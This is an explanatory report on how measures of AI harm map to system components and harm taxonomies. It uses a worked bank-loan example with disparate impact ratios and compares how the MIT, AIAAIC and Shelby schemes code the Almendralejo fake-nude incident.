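# How measures of AI harm map to data, models, outputs and user interaction

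## The parts of an AI system and the steps from a measurement to a harm

Measures of AI harm are procedures for checking whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is likely to hurt people, for instance by favouring one group over another, leaking private information or misleading its users. Until the early 2010s computer scientists evaluated AI systems mostly on performance, such as the share of predictions a system got right. They have since added measures of social and ethical qualities, and *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collects 791 of them from 257 papers. The European Union's AI Act also emphasises measurement as a way to find and limit harm.

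A measurement assigns a number to one aspect of a thing. Height in centimetres, for example, is a fair indication of a person's size but leaves out much of it. Measures of AI systems have the same limitation. An AI system also has several parts, and a number taken from one part may mean little for the others or for the people the system affects. Anyone reading such a number needs to know which part it came from and what else would have to happen before someone was harmed.

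For example, suppose a bank screens applications for home loans with a model trained on its records of past loans. The model recommends approving or refusing each new application. A chat assistant built on a language model then explains the recommendation to a loan officer, who can ask it questions and who makes the final decision. In a similar real case, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest Operations had failed to mitigate the risk that its AI underwriting models would disproportionately harm non-white and non-citizen customers (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). According to the National Law Review, the allegations covered the inputs, the models and the procedures for overriding the models.

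### Five components

A component is a part of an AI system that someone can measure. Rismani and colleagues use five, drawing on a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. Input, model and output come almost directly from that definition. The other two components cover the system as a whole and the people who use its outputs.

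| Component | In the bank | Something to measure there |
|---|---|---|
| Data/input | Records of past loans; each new application | Each group's share of the past loans |
| Model | The trained scoring model; the language model behind the assistant | How far a score moves when only the postcode changes |
| Output | Recommendations; the assistant's explanations | Share of each group recommended for approval |
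| User-output interaction | What officers make of a recommendation and its explanation | How often officers follow the recommendation |
| Full system | All of these running together under the bank's procedures | Final approval rates; total electricity use |

The OECD's data/input category covers both what goes into building a system and what the system receives once it is running. The difference matters because a bias in the old loan records can affect every applicant, while a typing error in one applicant's form affects only that applicant. The text of an explanation is an output, but the officer's trust in that text belongs to the user-output interaction.

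The analyst chooses where the full system ends. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to hazard analysis for engineers, describes a system as an abstraction that the analyst makes, and advises drawing its boundary around the parts that designers can at least partly control. By that advice, the bank's system includes the rules on overriding a recommendation but not the local housing market.

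### From an attribute to a harm

Rismani and colleagues connect measurement to harm through a chain of terms: attribute, measure, criterion, hazard and harm. An example with numbers, also invented, makes the chain easier to follow.

An attribute is an observable property of a component. Here it is the share of applicants in each of two groups, A and B, whom the model recommends for approval. In one month, 400 people from group A apply and the model recommends 240 of them, or 60%. In the same month, 200 people from group B apply and the model recommends 84, or 42%.

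A measure is a defined procedure that assigns a value to the attribute. One common choice is the disparate impact ratio, which divides the favourable rate of the disadvantaged group by that of the advantaged group:

disparate impact = (84 ÷ 200) ÷ (240 ÷ 400) = 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70

Whether 0.70 is acceptable depends on the criterion, which is the standard or threshold used to judge it. Many practitioners use the 80% rule, under which the disadvantaged group's rate should be at least 80% of the other group's. Group B would need a rate of 48%, or 96 recommendations, which is 12 more than it received. If the bank had set its threshold at 0.65, the same month's results would have passed. Rismani and colleagues treat the 80% rule as a heuristic that people use in place of exact parity, which is rarely feasible.

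A value outside the acceptable range indicates a hazard, which is a condition in which harm becomes possible. Here, the hazard is that the system gives members of group B too few favourable recommendations. Harm is an adverse experience that people have because a system is deployed and operated. Suppose one of the 116 group B applicants without a favourable recommendation is a nurse who would have repaid her loan. The officer is convinced by the assistant's explanation and turns her down, and she loses the flat she was trying to buy.

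The ratio of 0.70 contains no information about her or about which refusals were mistaken. The bank will struggle to identify those mistakes later because it never sees whether someone it turned away would have kept up the payments.

Engineers have long distinguished hazards from harms. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in its surroundings. If a chemical plant releases toxic material on a day when the wind carries it away from everyone nearby, the release is still a hazard. Engineers can do something about the release, even though they can't control the wind.

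Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) describes how the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. A few years earlier, a sister ship had crossed from Dover to Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and arrived without incident.

The bank's hazard can also cause no harm. The officer might overrule the model, or another lender might offer the nurse the same terms that afternoon. Harm can also occur without this hazard. Even with a ratio of 0.95, the bank could refuse a creditworthy applicant because somebody mistyped her income. A good value on one measure is evidence against one hazard, but other things can still go wrong.

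The two literatures use "hazard" slightly differently. For Leveson and Thomas, a hazard is always a condition of the whole system, so brake failure is only a possible cause of one. Rismani and colleagues also apply the word to a condition in a single component, so badly skewed loan records can count as a hazard. Their looser usage suits a catalogue of measures, most of which assess individual components, but it makes it easier to mistake a fault in one component for a danger to a person.

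Leveson and Thomas also advise keeping words like "unsafe" out of the description of a hazard, because they leave the dangerous condition unspecified. This advice applies well to AI systems. "The system treats group B unfairly" is too vague in the same way, while "The bank refuses applicants who meet its own lending standard" describes a condition that somebody could check. The rule that the bank has to enforce is then the reverse of that condition, that it must not refuse applicants who meet its standard.

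### Five kinds of harm

Rismani and colleagues sort the harms at the end of the chain into five categories from *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022), which derives them from a review of 172 articles and frameworks.

A system causes representational harm when it reproduces beliefs about social groups that keep an unjust hierarchy in place. It can do this by stereotyping a group, demeaning it or leaving it out. Latanya Sweeney found that online advertisements containing the word "arrest" appeared more often in searches for first names associated with Black people than in searches for those associated with white people. The bank's assistant would cause a similar harm if its explanations described applicants from one community as unreliable with money.

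The nurse's case is an allocative harm, which arises when a system withholds opportunities, resources or information from historically marginalised groups in areas such as housing, work or health care. Shelby and colleagues divide these harms into loss of opportunity and economic loss. Their examples include systems that wrongly deny mortgages and kidney transplants to people of colour.

A system can also work worse for some people than for others, which is a quality-of-service harm. Speech recognition is the standard example. Shelby and colleagues cite word error rates of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, or roughly 35 and 19 errors per hundred words. Some speakers then change how they talk to be understood, and the category includes that extra effort and the feeling of exclusion that can come with it. In the bank, this harm might affect loan officers who write in a second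 language, if the assistant gave them poorer answers.

Interpersonal harms, a broader group, occur when a system adversely affects relations between people or communities. They include loss of control over one's own affairs, harassment or violence through technology, damage to health and well-being, and violations of privacy. In one example, a retailer's analytics correctly inferred that a young woman was pregnant before her father knew. A lender holds data that allows similar inferences, and its assistant could disclose an applicant's illness to an officer who had no reason to know.

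Social system harms, which Shelby and colleagues also call societal harms, are larger-scale effects on public knowledge, culture, politics, the economy or the environment. People often feel them indirectly, and may not be able to trace them to a single incident. One example is the energy and water used to train and run models. Another would be districts gradually losing access to credit because many banks bought the same screening model and it marked those districts down, even if no single refusal looked unusual.

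The categories overlap, as Shelby and colleagues acknowledge. A speech recogniser that fails on a video job application causes the applicant a quality-of-service harm and quite possibly an allocative one. If the bank had refused the nurse because of a stereotype in the old loan records, her case would be representational as well as allocative.

### Why it matters which component was measured

System safety engineering, the field in which Leveson works, treats safety as an emergent property, one that arises from the way a system's parts interact. The whole can therefore be unsafe even if each part passes its tests. According to Leveson and Thomas, studying the parts separately and adding up the results works in general only if the parts operate independently, behave the same way alone as they do together, and are not subject to feedback loops or other indirect effects. It must also be possible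 to examine their interactions two at a time. Safety usually does not meet these conditions. Weight does, and electricity use comes fairly close, so it makes sense to add up the consumption of the bank's separate models.

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, shows how this can happen. When the lander extended its legs during descent, the movement produced spurious signals in very sensitive sensors. Engineers expected this noise, and the legs were working properly. The control software registered the signals as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the descent engines about 40 metres above the surface. Every part had met its requirements, but nobody had accounted for how the legs and the software would interact. *Engineering a Safer World* concludes that safety is "a system property, not a component property".

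People are also part of the system. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose rudder pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals held up in real aircraft. The pedals broke because the simulator's software left out the small dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop. Without that cue, the pilots braked longer and harder, which stronger pedals would not have changed.

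These hand-picked cases show that such accidents happen, but not how common they are, and Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, grants that many losses still come from failed components. She argues that software usually contributes to a loss by doing exactly what its developers intended, in a setting where that behaviour is unsafe. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applied her lessons to AI, and *From Silos to Systems* (2024) treats AI harms as emerging from interactions among technical components, people and institutions. As *From Silos to Systems* acknowledges, engineers have traditionally used these methods where everyone agrees on what counts as unsafe, such as an aircraft that could crash. People agree much less about what a fair approval rate would be, so the methods fit AI imperfectly.

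The bank can have the same problem as the lander. Suppose it retrains its model after the bad month. The model still recommends 240 of 400 applicants from group A (60%), and now recommends 102 of 200 from group B (51%). The ratio is 0.85, so the output passes the 80% rule. Officers, however, may overturn a refusal. The assistant's explanations are accurate, but those that cite a short credit history sound final, so officers seldom look further. Short histories are more common in group B. The officers overturn 40 of the 160 refusals in group A and 8 of the 98 in group B. The bank therefore lends to 280 people in group A (70%) and 110 in group B (55%), and the ratio falls to 0.79, just below the 0.8 that the rule requires.

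The choice of component affects what an evaluator can find. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) discuss evaluations that report performance separately for different groups of people. They argue that testing the whole system makes it easier to uncover disparities that will lead directly to harms once the system is in use, while testing components makes it easier to uncover the causes. The bank needs both kinds of test, because final approval rates reveal the 0.79, and a separate check on the model's output, at 0.85, narrows the search to what happens after the recommendation reaches an officer.

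The claim is only about what is "easier", and Barocas and colleagues apply it to gaps in performance between groups, which they describe as just one type of fairness-related harm. *Responsible AI measures dataset for ethics evaluation of AI systems* (Rismani, Davis and colleagues, 2025) restates the claim more strongly, presenting system-level assessment as necessary for revealing the disparities tied to harm. The weaker version is easier to defend, because a component test can sometimes expose a harmful disparity by itself, as the original ratio of 0.70 might have done. Even a test of the whole system does not measure the harm itself, since final approval rates do not record what happened to the people the bank refused.

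Component tests can also mislead when one part depends on another. Barocas and colleagues give the example of testing a face-identification system only on images in which software has already detected a face, which leaves out everyone whose face the detector missed. Testing the bank's model on stored applications in a laboratory would similarly leave out the officer's decisions to accept or overturn its outputs. Testing the system where it is used includes those decisions, but it costs more, and outsiders often cannot do it without the organisation's cooperation. Careful test design can overcome some of these limits. Koenecke and colleagues could test only the complete products when they studied five commercial speech recognisers, but they compared Black and white speakers saying the same sequences of words. They could therefore be fairly sure that the higher error rates for Black speakers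 came from the part of each system that models sound.

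## How harm taxonomies are built

The five kinds of harm described for the bank make up a harm taxonomy, a set of categories for sorting harms. Other researchers have sorted much the same harms into seven, nine or eleven categories. Whoever builds a taxonomy has to choose the boundaries between categories, and those choices limit what anyone can later count.

Taxonomy builders usually work through six steps. They decide what kind of thing to classify, choose their sources, and borrow or draft initial categories. They then code a pilot set by assigning a sample of items to those categories under written rules. They split or merge the categories that worked badly, and eventually stop. Most builders start from published literature or incident records, and a few draw on ethical theory.

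### Deciding what to classify

A list of what can go wrong with AI might contain harms, risks, causes or failures. In the bank example, the nurse losing a flat is a harm, and the chance that next month's applicants will lose theirs is a risk. Skewed loan records are a possible cause, and the model's misjudgment of people with short credit histories is a failure. A list that mixes all four can count the same event several times.

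Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) built the categories in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* for the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. They classified harms rather than causes or risks so that the general public could use the categories and so that the scheme would not depend on any one technology. As a result, a harm code alone does not show how someone might have prevented the incident.

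*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), by a team based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), classifies risks. Some of its source frameworks described how, when or why a risk arises, while others described the damage, under headings such as privacy or misinformation. Entries from one kind of framework did not fit the categories of the other, so the team built two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system brought about the risk, whether the outcome was intended, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

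The MIT domain taxonomy still mixes hazards with harms, as its makers acknowledge, so the number of entries in its domains is not a count of harms. Its subdomains include "environmental harm" but also "lack of transparency or interpretability", which is a property of a system and may never hurt anybody.

### Choosing sources and first categories

Shelby and colleagues built their five categories from computing research. They searched for general phrases such as "AI harm" and for "allocative harm" and "representational harm", because those two terms had dominated the machine-learning literature since 2017. The search produced 85 papers. They found 125 more by following citations and searching the publications of relevant organisations, then excluded 38, leaving 172. Searching for the two terms favours papers that already use them, so their prominence in the taxonomy partly reflects the search.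 The team also acknowledges that its academic sources leave out community advocacy and mostly share a Eurocentric outlook.

The MIT team collected whole frameworks instead of individual studies. Its searches returned 17,288 records, and it screened 7,945 of them using software that moves likely matches to the front of the queue. One condition for stopping was finding 50 irrelevant records in a row. By the 2026 version, the team had gathered 74 frameworks containing 1,725 risks, through searches and later recommendations from experts. It excluded frameworks that cover a single sector or a single category of risk, so a detailed classification of errors in medical AI would not qualify.

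The team adapted its first categories from existing taxonomies using best-fit framework synthesis. In this method, researchers try to code every item with an existing taxonomy and change the taxonomy wherever items do not fit. The domain taxonomy began as a 2022 classification of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas. The causal taxonomy began as Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 classification of pathways to dangerous AI, which sorted pathways by timing (before or after deployment) and origin (on purpose, by mistake, from the environment, or independently within the AI system).

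Borrowing a framework saves work and keeps familiar names, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that it also shapes how they see risks. Six of their seven domains come directly from Weidinger's six areas. The 74 frameworks also include Weidinger's taxonomy, two related papers by overlapping teams, and the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues. If many frameworks contain a similar category, some of that agreement comes from researchers reading each other's work.

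The AIAAIC taxonomy draws on more than 1,500 incidents and issues, documented in an estimated 10,000 or more news, legal and research reports. Using incidents ties the categories to real events, but only to those that a journalist, court or researcher noticed. A slow loss of credit across whole districts, for example, may never produce an event for anyone to report. The AIAAIC group also consulted existing taxonomies and human rights charters for its first version, and asked outside experts to comment on that version.

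### Coding, splitting and merging

Testing draft categories on a pilot set of risks shows which ones people can use. The MIT team kept an unusually detailed log of how it built its domain taxonomy. One researcher coded 100 risks with Weidinger's categories and found that those that fit poorly were most often about system failures, security weaknesses, and competition or poor governance. The team added a seventh domain for failures and safety, and new subcategories for the rest. After another 100 risks, it broadened labels written for language models and added a subcategory for the welfare of AI systems. The same researcher then coded the 577 risks that remained at the time. Finally, the team split a subcategory on AI systems that pursue their own goals into one for what a system does and one for what it is capable of doing.

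Giving a harm its own category makes it possible to count that harm separately. AI welfare has its own subdomain even though only 3% of the frameworks mention it, while sexual imagery shares a subdomain with plagiarism and financial scams. A subdomain's breadth therefore need not reflect how many people its harms affect.

The causal taxonomy changed more. Coders could not decide what counted as a "cause", since intent and timing seemed to be part of it, so they replaced the word with "actor". A reviewer then objected that a tool someone uses is not an actor, so the team changed "actor" to "entity". The team also cut the options under each heading to two main ones and an "other". That made coding easier, but risks that arise from interaction between people and AI systems now fall under "other", together with risks whose source was unclear. About a fifth of the coded risks were coded as "other".

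Shelby and colleagues mostly merged overlapping labels, such as "physical harm" and "physical injury", and generally kept the one that papers used most. They adopted established names for allocative, representational and quality-of-service harms, which absorbed 11, 14 and 10 of the initial codes. The other two categories, interpersonal and societal harms, took shape during the analysis and absorbed 66 and 68 codes, nearly 80% of the total. Shelby and colleagues wanted a manageable number of headings for practitioners who know little about harms. As a result, stalking through a car's app and a leak of medical data both count as interpersonal harms, although a tester would need quite different measures to detect them.

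At AIAAIC, many people coded the same incidents. Between February and April 2024, volunteers made more than 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents over nine rounds, and the group revised definitions where their answers diverged. The result has 69 specific harms under nine types:

- autonomy
- physical
- psychological
- reputational
- financial and business
- human rights and civil liberties
- societal and cultural
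- political and economic
- environmental

Builders also have to decide how many codes an item can receive. AIAAIC annotators can list every harm they find in an incident and mark each as actual or potential. MIT coders chose the single most relevant subdomain, even though the domains overlap. Allowing several codes preserves more of what happened, but the totals then exceed the number of incidents. Coders limited to one code avoid this problem but have to judge which aspect matters most.

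### Deciding when to stop

Shelby and colleagues stopped looking for papers at theoretical saturation, the point at which further papers yield no new themes. The MIT team stopped revising its categories when every relevant risk fit into them. The 2026 version places 1,506 of the 1,725 risks, or 87%, in a domain. The rest lacked detail or did not meet the team's definition of a risk. The AIAAIC group has no plan to stop revising its taxonomy, and expects to add specific harms more often than new types of harm.

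When a review reaches saturation, for example because its 172nd paper contains no new harm, computing researchers may have no more harms to describe, but people outside the literature may still be experiencing others. Continuing to revise the taxonomy helps capture those harms, but incidents coded under old categories may no longer be comparable with new ones. Leaving the categories alone can be worse. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a taxonomy of AI methods that predates the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and would now place most incidents under "other".

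### Checking categories against ethical theory

Literature and incidents can show which harms people have described or reported, but not whether something ought to count as a harm. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) uses ethics to address that question. Its taxonomy, HARM66+, has more than 66 types of harm in eleven categories. Six cover harms to people, such as bodily injury or the loss of a job. The other five cover harms to things such as infrastructure, businesses, political institutions and ecosystems.

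Ethical theory served mainly as a check, since many of the harms came from existing literature. Khan and Prithula rated how directly each of eleven theories would condemn each category. They judged that utilitarianism condemns psychological harm directly because it reduces well-being, while natural law theory, which focuses on bodily integrity, does so only indirectly. Their averages match a scale of 3 for direct concern, 2 for indirect and 1 for conditional. Physical or medical harm received ten direct ratings and one indirect:

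(10 × 3 + 1 × 2) ÷ 11 = 2.91

Digital and technological harm scored lowest, with two direct ratings, three indirect and six conditional:

(2 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 6 × 1) ÷ 11 = 1.64

Khan and Prithula report statistically significant agreement for all eleven categories, but this means little. Their figures match a test of whether the average score differs from zero. They gave no category a neutral rating, so every score was at least 1 and a significant result was almost guaranteed. The ratings also depend on how one reads each theory.

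They tested each category by imagining it removed and asking whether some morally important harms would then be impossible to express without losing part of their meaning. All eleven categories passed, but the types of harm within them overlap. Surveillance and privacy come under digital harm, for example, while losses of medical, social and financial privacy come under reputational harm. Political oppression appears in two categories. The test may show that each category contains something distinctive, but it does not achieve the design aim of making the categories mutually exclusive.

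Theory is most useful for identifying harm to victims who cannot complain. Khan and Prithula's list of those who can suffer harm includes animals, ecosystems and dead people whose identity or reputation someone misuses. A taxonomy based on complaints would probably omit many of these cases.

### What happened and why it happened

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harms and near-harms involving AI, hosts several taxonomies rather than relying on a single official one. Sidhu and colleagues divide these taxonomies by whether they classify the harm or its cause.

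The harm framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm. It also distinguishes harms that have occurred from those that may yet occur. The MIT domain taxonomy also classifies harms, although it mixes them with hazards. Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) classifies causes instead, recording what a system was for, what technology it used and what technical fault made it fail. An entry might list face recognition, transformer network and unrepresentative data, with each label marked as known or potential. The MIT causal taxonomy also classifies causes, but in broader categories.

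Harm codes and cause codes can't replace each other. The nurse lost the same opportunity whether the cause was biased loan records, a mistyped income or an officer who trusted a poor explanation, but the bank would need a different repair in each case. A single fault can also cause different harms. One that exposes customers' addresses might only annoy one person but lead a violent former partner to another. Someone who wants to know how people suffered needs the harm codes, and an engineer deciding which component to test needs the cause codes.

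The MIT coders recorded the cause of each risk as its source presented it, without investigating the actual cause. They attributed 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, and placed 62% after deployment and 13% before it. These figures are shares of entries in published frameworks, so they do not show how often AI systems or humans cause harm.

### One incident under three taxonomies

In September 2023, fake nude images of schoolgirls began circulating in Almendralejo, a town in south-western Spain. Boys had used a commercial app to make them from ordinary clothed photographs. More than 20 girls reported receiving such images of themselves, according to press coverage in the AI Incident Database (*Incident 610*). Police identified 11 local boys who had made the images or shared them in messaging groups, and the images reached at least four of the town's five middle schools. In a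 report in the same database, the mother of a 14-year-old said the girls would not leave the house. Spain's data protection agency later fined those responsible, its first sanction over AI-generated sexual content involving minors, according to the OECD's *Spain Fines Minors for AI-Generated Sexual Images of Adolescents* (2025).

The MIT codes below come from the database, where software assigned them. The others follow from the definitions in each taxonomy.

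| Taxonomy | Codes | What stands out | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelby and colleagues | Interpersonal harm: technology-facilitated violence, with privacy violation and diminished well-being | The images were a form of abuse | Who supplied the app, and how it worked |
| MIT | Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation; human, intentional, post-deployment | People misused AI deliberately | The sexual nature of the harm; the app's developer |
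| AIAAIC | Autonomy, psychological, reputational, human rights | One act hurt each girl in several ways | Who acted, and why |

The description of the MIT subdomain explicitly includes humiliating or sexual imagery, so the domain code fits even though it looks like a mistake. The label is misleading, because somebody who reads only the headings would group the girls' experience with plagiarism and financial fraud, and would mistake a rise in fake nudes for a rise in scams.

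The causal codes have a different gap, which is that they leave out the app's developers. "Human, intentional, post-deployment" describes the boys accurately and is the most common combination in the MIT repository, with 18% of all risks. But the developers had chosen to make a tool for undressing people in photographs before any boy in Almendralejo opened it. Each heading allows only one value, so a code that describes the users can't also describe the developers. The AI Incident Database does list developers and perpetrators separately elsewhere in the entry. A GMF coder would face another difficulty, since the app did what its makers intended and there was no technical fault to record.

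The AIAAIC scheme usefully distinguishes actual from potential harm. According to the reports, the girls were distressed, so an annotator could mark psychological harm as actual. The reports mention the spread of the images to pornographic sites only as a fear, so harm from that would be potential. These codes describe the girls' experience more fully than the MIT codes do, but they don't cover the boys or the developers.

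Specialists can categorize harms differently again. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a study of incidents involving children, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded the case as sexualization rather than psychological harm, because the harm lay in how others saw the girls depicted. They also point out that the girls never used the app. A measure of how users respond to its outputs would therefore have left them out.

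### One shared taxonomy or several

The main argument for a shared taxonomy is that researchers often use one word for different problems. Slattery and colleagues note that "privacy" can mean that a model leaks its training data or that a government watches its citizens. A shared taxonomy also shows what each framework leaves out. The 74 frameworks cover an average of 8 of the 24 MIT subdomains, so a company that relied on one could overlook most of the rest.

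Shared categories also let researchers compare records made for other purposes. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, used the MIT subdomains to match 1,901 incidents with the risk warnings that the companies involved had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In half of the incidents, the companies did not disclose that type of risk either before the incident or in the next regular filing.

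The breadth of the categories affects that result. The share of missed incidents fell to 42% when Allmendinger and colleagues used the seven broad domains, and to 26% when they counted a warning about any AI harm. Broad categories produce more matches because they group different harms together. For instance, a company's warning about inaccurate chatbot answers would count as a warning about damage to the whole information ecosystem. The gap remained at every level, so it does not depend on using the 24 subdomains, but anyone quoting the 50% should also say how fine the categories were.

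A general scheme can also be too coarse for the people who need it most. Jiao and colleagues kept the broad structure of earlier taxonomies but had to add types such as sexual exploitation and compulsive use, because the general types left out important details of these cases. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) used the AIAAIC types to rank harms by severity. The MIT subdomains would have suited that purpose less well because some describe conditions that have not yet hurt anyone.

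Sidhu and colleagues distinguish definitions from taxonomies. Conflicting legal definitions of an "incident" cause trouble because a definition determines what a company must report. Different taxonomies can coexist because they help answer different questions about the same event. That seems right for the Almendralejo case, where the MIT causal codes and the AIAAIC harm types together give more information than either does alone. A database can use one scheme for comparisons across sources and add specialised codes where they help.

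Harm taxonomies are hard to complete and maintain because they take so much labour. According to Sidhu and colleagues, none of the taxonomies in the AI Incident Database covers all of the database's incidents. Abercrombie and colleagues report that their single taxonomy had already taken hundreds of hours of volunteers' time, and they doubt they can keep up that effort in the long term.

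## How a measure is assigned to a component and a harm

Rismani and colleagues coded all 791 measures in their collection by hand. For each measure, they recorded the component it assesses, the kind of harm it is meant to detect, and several other details. Any conclusion drawn from the collection about which parts of AI systems researchers measure well or poorly depends on these codes.

### Finding the measures

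The team began with a scoping review, a systematic search that maps the literature in a field. They built the search around eleven ethical principles that Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena had drawn from AI ethics guidelines in 2019: fairness, transparency, trust, privacy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, freedom and autonomy, sustainability, solidarity and dignity.

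Each query combined words for measurement, words for AI and its uses, and words for one of the principles, such as "justice" for fairness. The team searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery and the publications of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers for papers from January 2017 to August 2023. Full-text searches for the more common principles returned up to 8,000 papers, too many of them irrelevant, so the team searched only titles, abstracts and keywords, and required the terms to appear within three to five words of one another. It tried 108 queries, checked the first 50 results of each, and kept 22 of the queries.

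Those 22 queries returned 1,677 papers. The team found another 310 in reference lists, including influential work from 2011 to 2016 and papers from machine-learning conferences outside the two databases. Three experts suggested 40 more. After removing duplicates, the team screened the titles and abstracts of 1,618 papers. At least two reviewers voted on each paper, and the lead researcher settled disagreements. The team then read 593 papers in full and included 257.

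A paper qualified only if it had passed peer review, addressed one of the eleven principles and fully described how to take the measurement. The team left out embodied systems such as self-driving cars. The collection also contains no tests that AI companies publish only in their own reports and nothing published after 2023, so it lacks most of the tests people now run on chatbots and AI agents.

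Many papers contained several measures, so a research assistant separated them into the 791 entries, an average of about three per paper. Each entry is a measure as one paper uses it, so the same formula can appear more than once. For example, the Hellinger distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are, appears in a study of music recommendations and in a study of detecting changes in the data that a deployed image classifier receives. The team published the entries as the Responsible AI Measures Dataset and plans to let other researchers add to it.

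### What the coders recorded

The coders chose each measure's principle, component and harm from fixed lists. An entry could have more than one principle or component.

The team also recorded the type of assessment. Mathematical assessments use equations or formal logic, and statistical assessments use patterns in data. Behavioural assessments record what users do, while self-reported assessments record what users say they think or feel.

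The team had no ready-made list of codes for the criterion, the attribute or the hazard, so it wrote those codes as it read. It added the criteria on a second pass through the entries. The lead researcher and a senior colleague reviewed 100 measures together, the colleague reviewed another 100, and the lead researcher reviewed the other 591.

The downloadable dataset may not include all of these fields. In the paper that documents it, Rismani and colleagues list 16 columns, and none is for the attribute or the hazard. Their earlier paper describes a version with 18 columns that includes both. Someone with the shorter version can look up every measure of allocative harm, but has to work out which hazard each one would reveal.

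To choose a harm, the coders looked at the measure, how researchers take it, the kind of AI system, the criterion and the source paper's main contribution. They recorded a primary harm and, where it seemed to apply, a secondary one. Many measures could signal several harms, and in those cases the coders followed the source paper's framing. For example, a model's recommendations might be less precise for group B than for group A. That gap counts as an allocative harm in a paper about people losing access to loans, but as a quality-of-service harm in a paper about software that works unreliably for some of its users.

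The two uses of the Hellinger distance share a formula but have codes for different harms. In the music study, it compares the mix of artists that a system recommends, by gender for instance, with what the listener chose before. Rismani and colleagues code this as quality of service, because a large distance suggests that the recommendations suit some listeners badly. They file the image-classifier study under responsibility and non-maleficence, and every measure under those principles has a code for interpersonal or social system harm.

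Assigning harm codes according to the source paper's framing is reasonable, since a formula alone seldom determines who might get hurt. But a count of these codes indicates only which harms researchers had in mind when they wrote their papers. A measure can have a code for allocative harm even if nobody has checked that it detects lost loans or jobs.

### Three measures coded from start to finish

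Suppose three research papers each apply one measure to the bank that screens home loans.

One paper runs an embedding association test on the language model behind the assistant. A language model represents words as lists of numbers, called embeddings, and words that people use in similar ways tend to get similar lists. The test checks whether names common in group A are closer than names common in group B to the words "reliable" or "unreliable". The researchers take the embeddings from the trained model without asking the assistant to write anything, so the component is the model. The hazard, in Rismani and colleagues' terms, is that learned embeddings reinforce stereotypes, and the harm is representational.

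Another paper calculates the disparate impact ratio from the bank's recommendations, which are outputs. The researchers use the ratio to judge the trained model, and they may adjust the model if the ratio is too low. A coder could therefore reasonably assign the measure to both the output and model components. The harm is allocative, as in the nurse's case.

In the last paper, loan officers rate from 1 to 7 how far they agree with statements such as "I can rely on the assistant's explanations". This is a self-reported measure of the user-output interaction. The harm it signals is harder to identify. High trust is good only if the explanations are sound, so there is no obvious criterion for judging the score. If the paper is about officers relying on the assistant too much, the harm is interpersonal, a category that includes loss of agency. If it is about whether officers understand the system,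 the coder might choose social system harm, where Rismani and colleagues put most measures of transparency. They acknowledge that they had difficulty determining which hazards and harms such self-reported measures signal.

| Field | Embedding association test | Disparate impact ratio | Trust scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Fairness | Fairness | Trust |
| Component | Model | Model and output | User-output interaction |
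| Assessment type | Mathematical | Statistical | Self-reported |
| Criterion | Both groups' names equally close to "unreliable" | At least 0.80 | None stated |
| Attribute | How the model represents each group | How favourable recommendations are distributed | Officers' stated trust |
| Hazard | Embeddings reinforce a stereotype | One group gets too few favourable recommendations | Officers rely on the assistant too much |
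| Primary harm | Representational | Allocative | Interpersonal |

The trust scale also shows why the field for a secondary harm is useful. The officers answer the questions and may lose some control over their own decisions, but the nurse loses the flat. A coder who considered only the system's users would miss the harm to her, so the entry includes allocative harm as a secondary code.

### Measures with more than one component

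Many other measures fit two components, as the disparate impact ratio does. Rismani and colleagues assigned 453 measures to the model, 337 to the output, 201 to the user-output interaction and 128 to data/input. These counts add up to 1,119, but the collection has only 791 measures. About 22 more assignments are to the full system, which brings the average to about 1.4 components per measure.

As shares of the 791 measures, the four counts are 57.3%, 42.6%, 25.4% and 16.2%. They total 141.5% because some measures assess more than one component. The shares for model and output happen to add up to 99.9%, which on their own could wrongly suggest that every measure assesses one or the other and nothing else is measured.

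The breakdown by harm shows how much the two overlap. Of the 198 measures of allocative harm, 166 have the model code and 138 have the output code. Since there are only 198 measures to share those codes, some must have both:

166 + 138 − 198 = 106

So at least 106 of the 198 count as measures of both the model and the output. The same calculation gives at least 53 of the 104 measures of representational harm. For quality-of-service harm, 48 of the 53 measures assess the model or the output. Subtracting the codes for the other harms from the overall totals leaves 45 model codes and 44 output codes for those 48 measures, so 41 have both. In total, at least 200 measures have both codes, so at most 590 of the 791, or about 75%, assess the model or the output.

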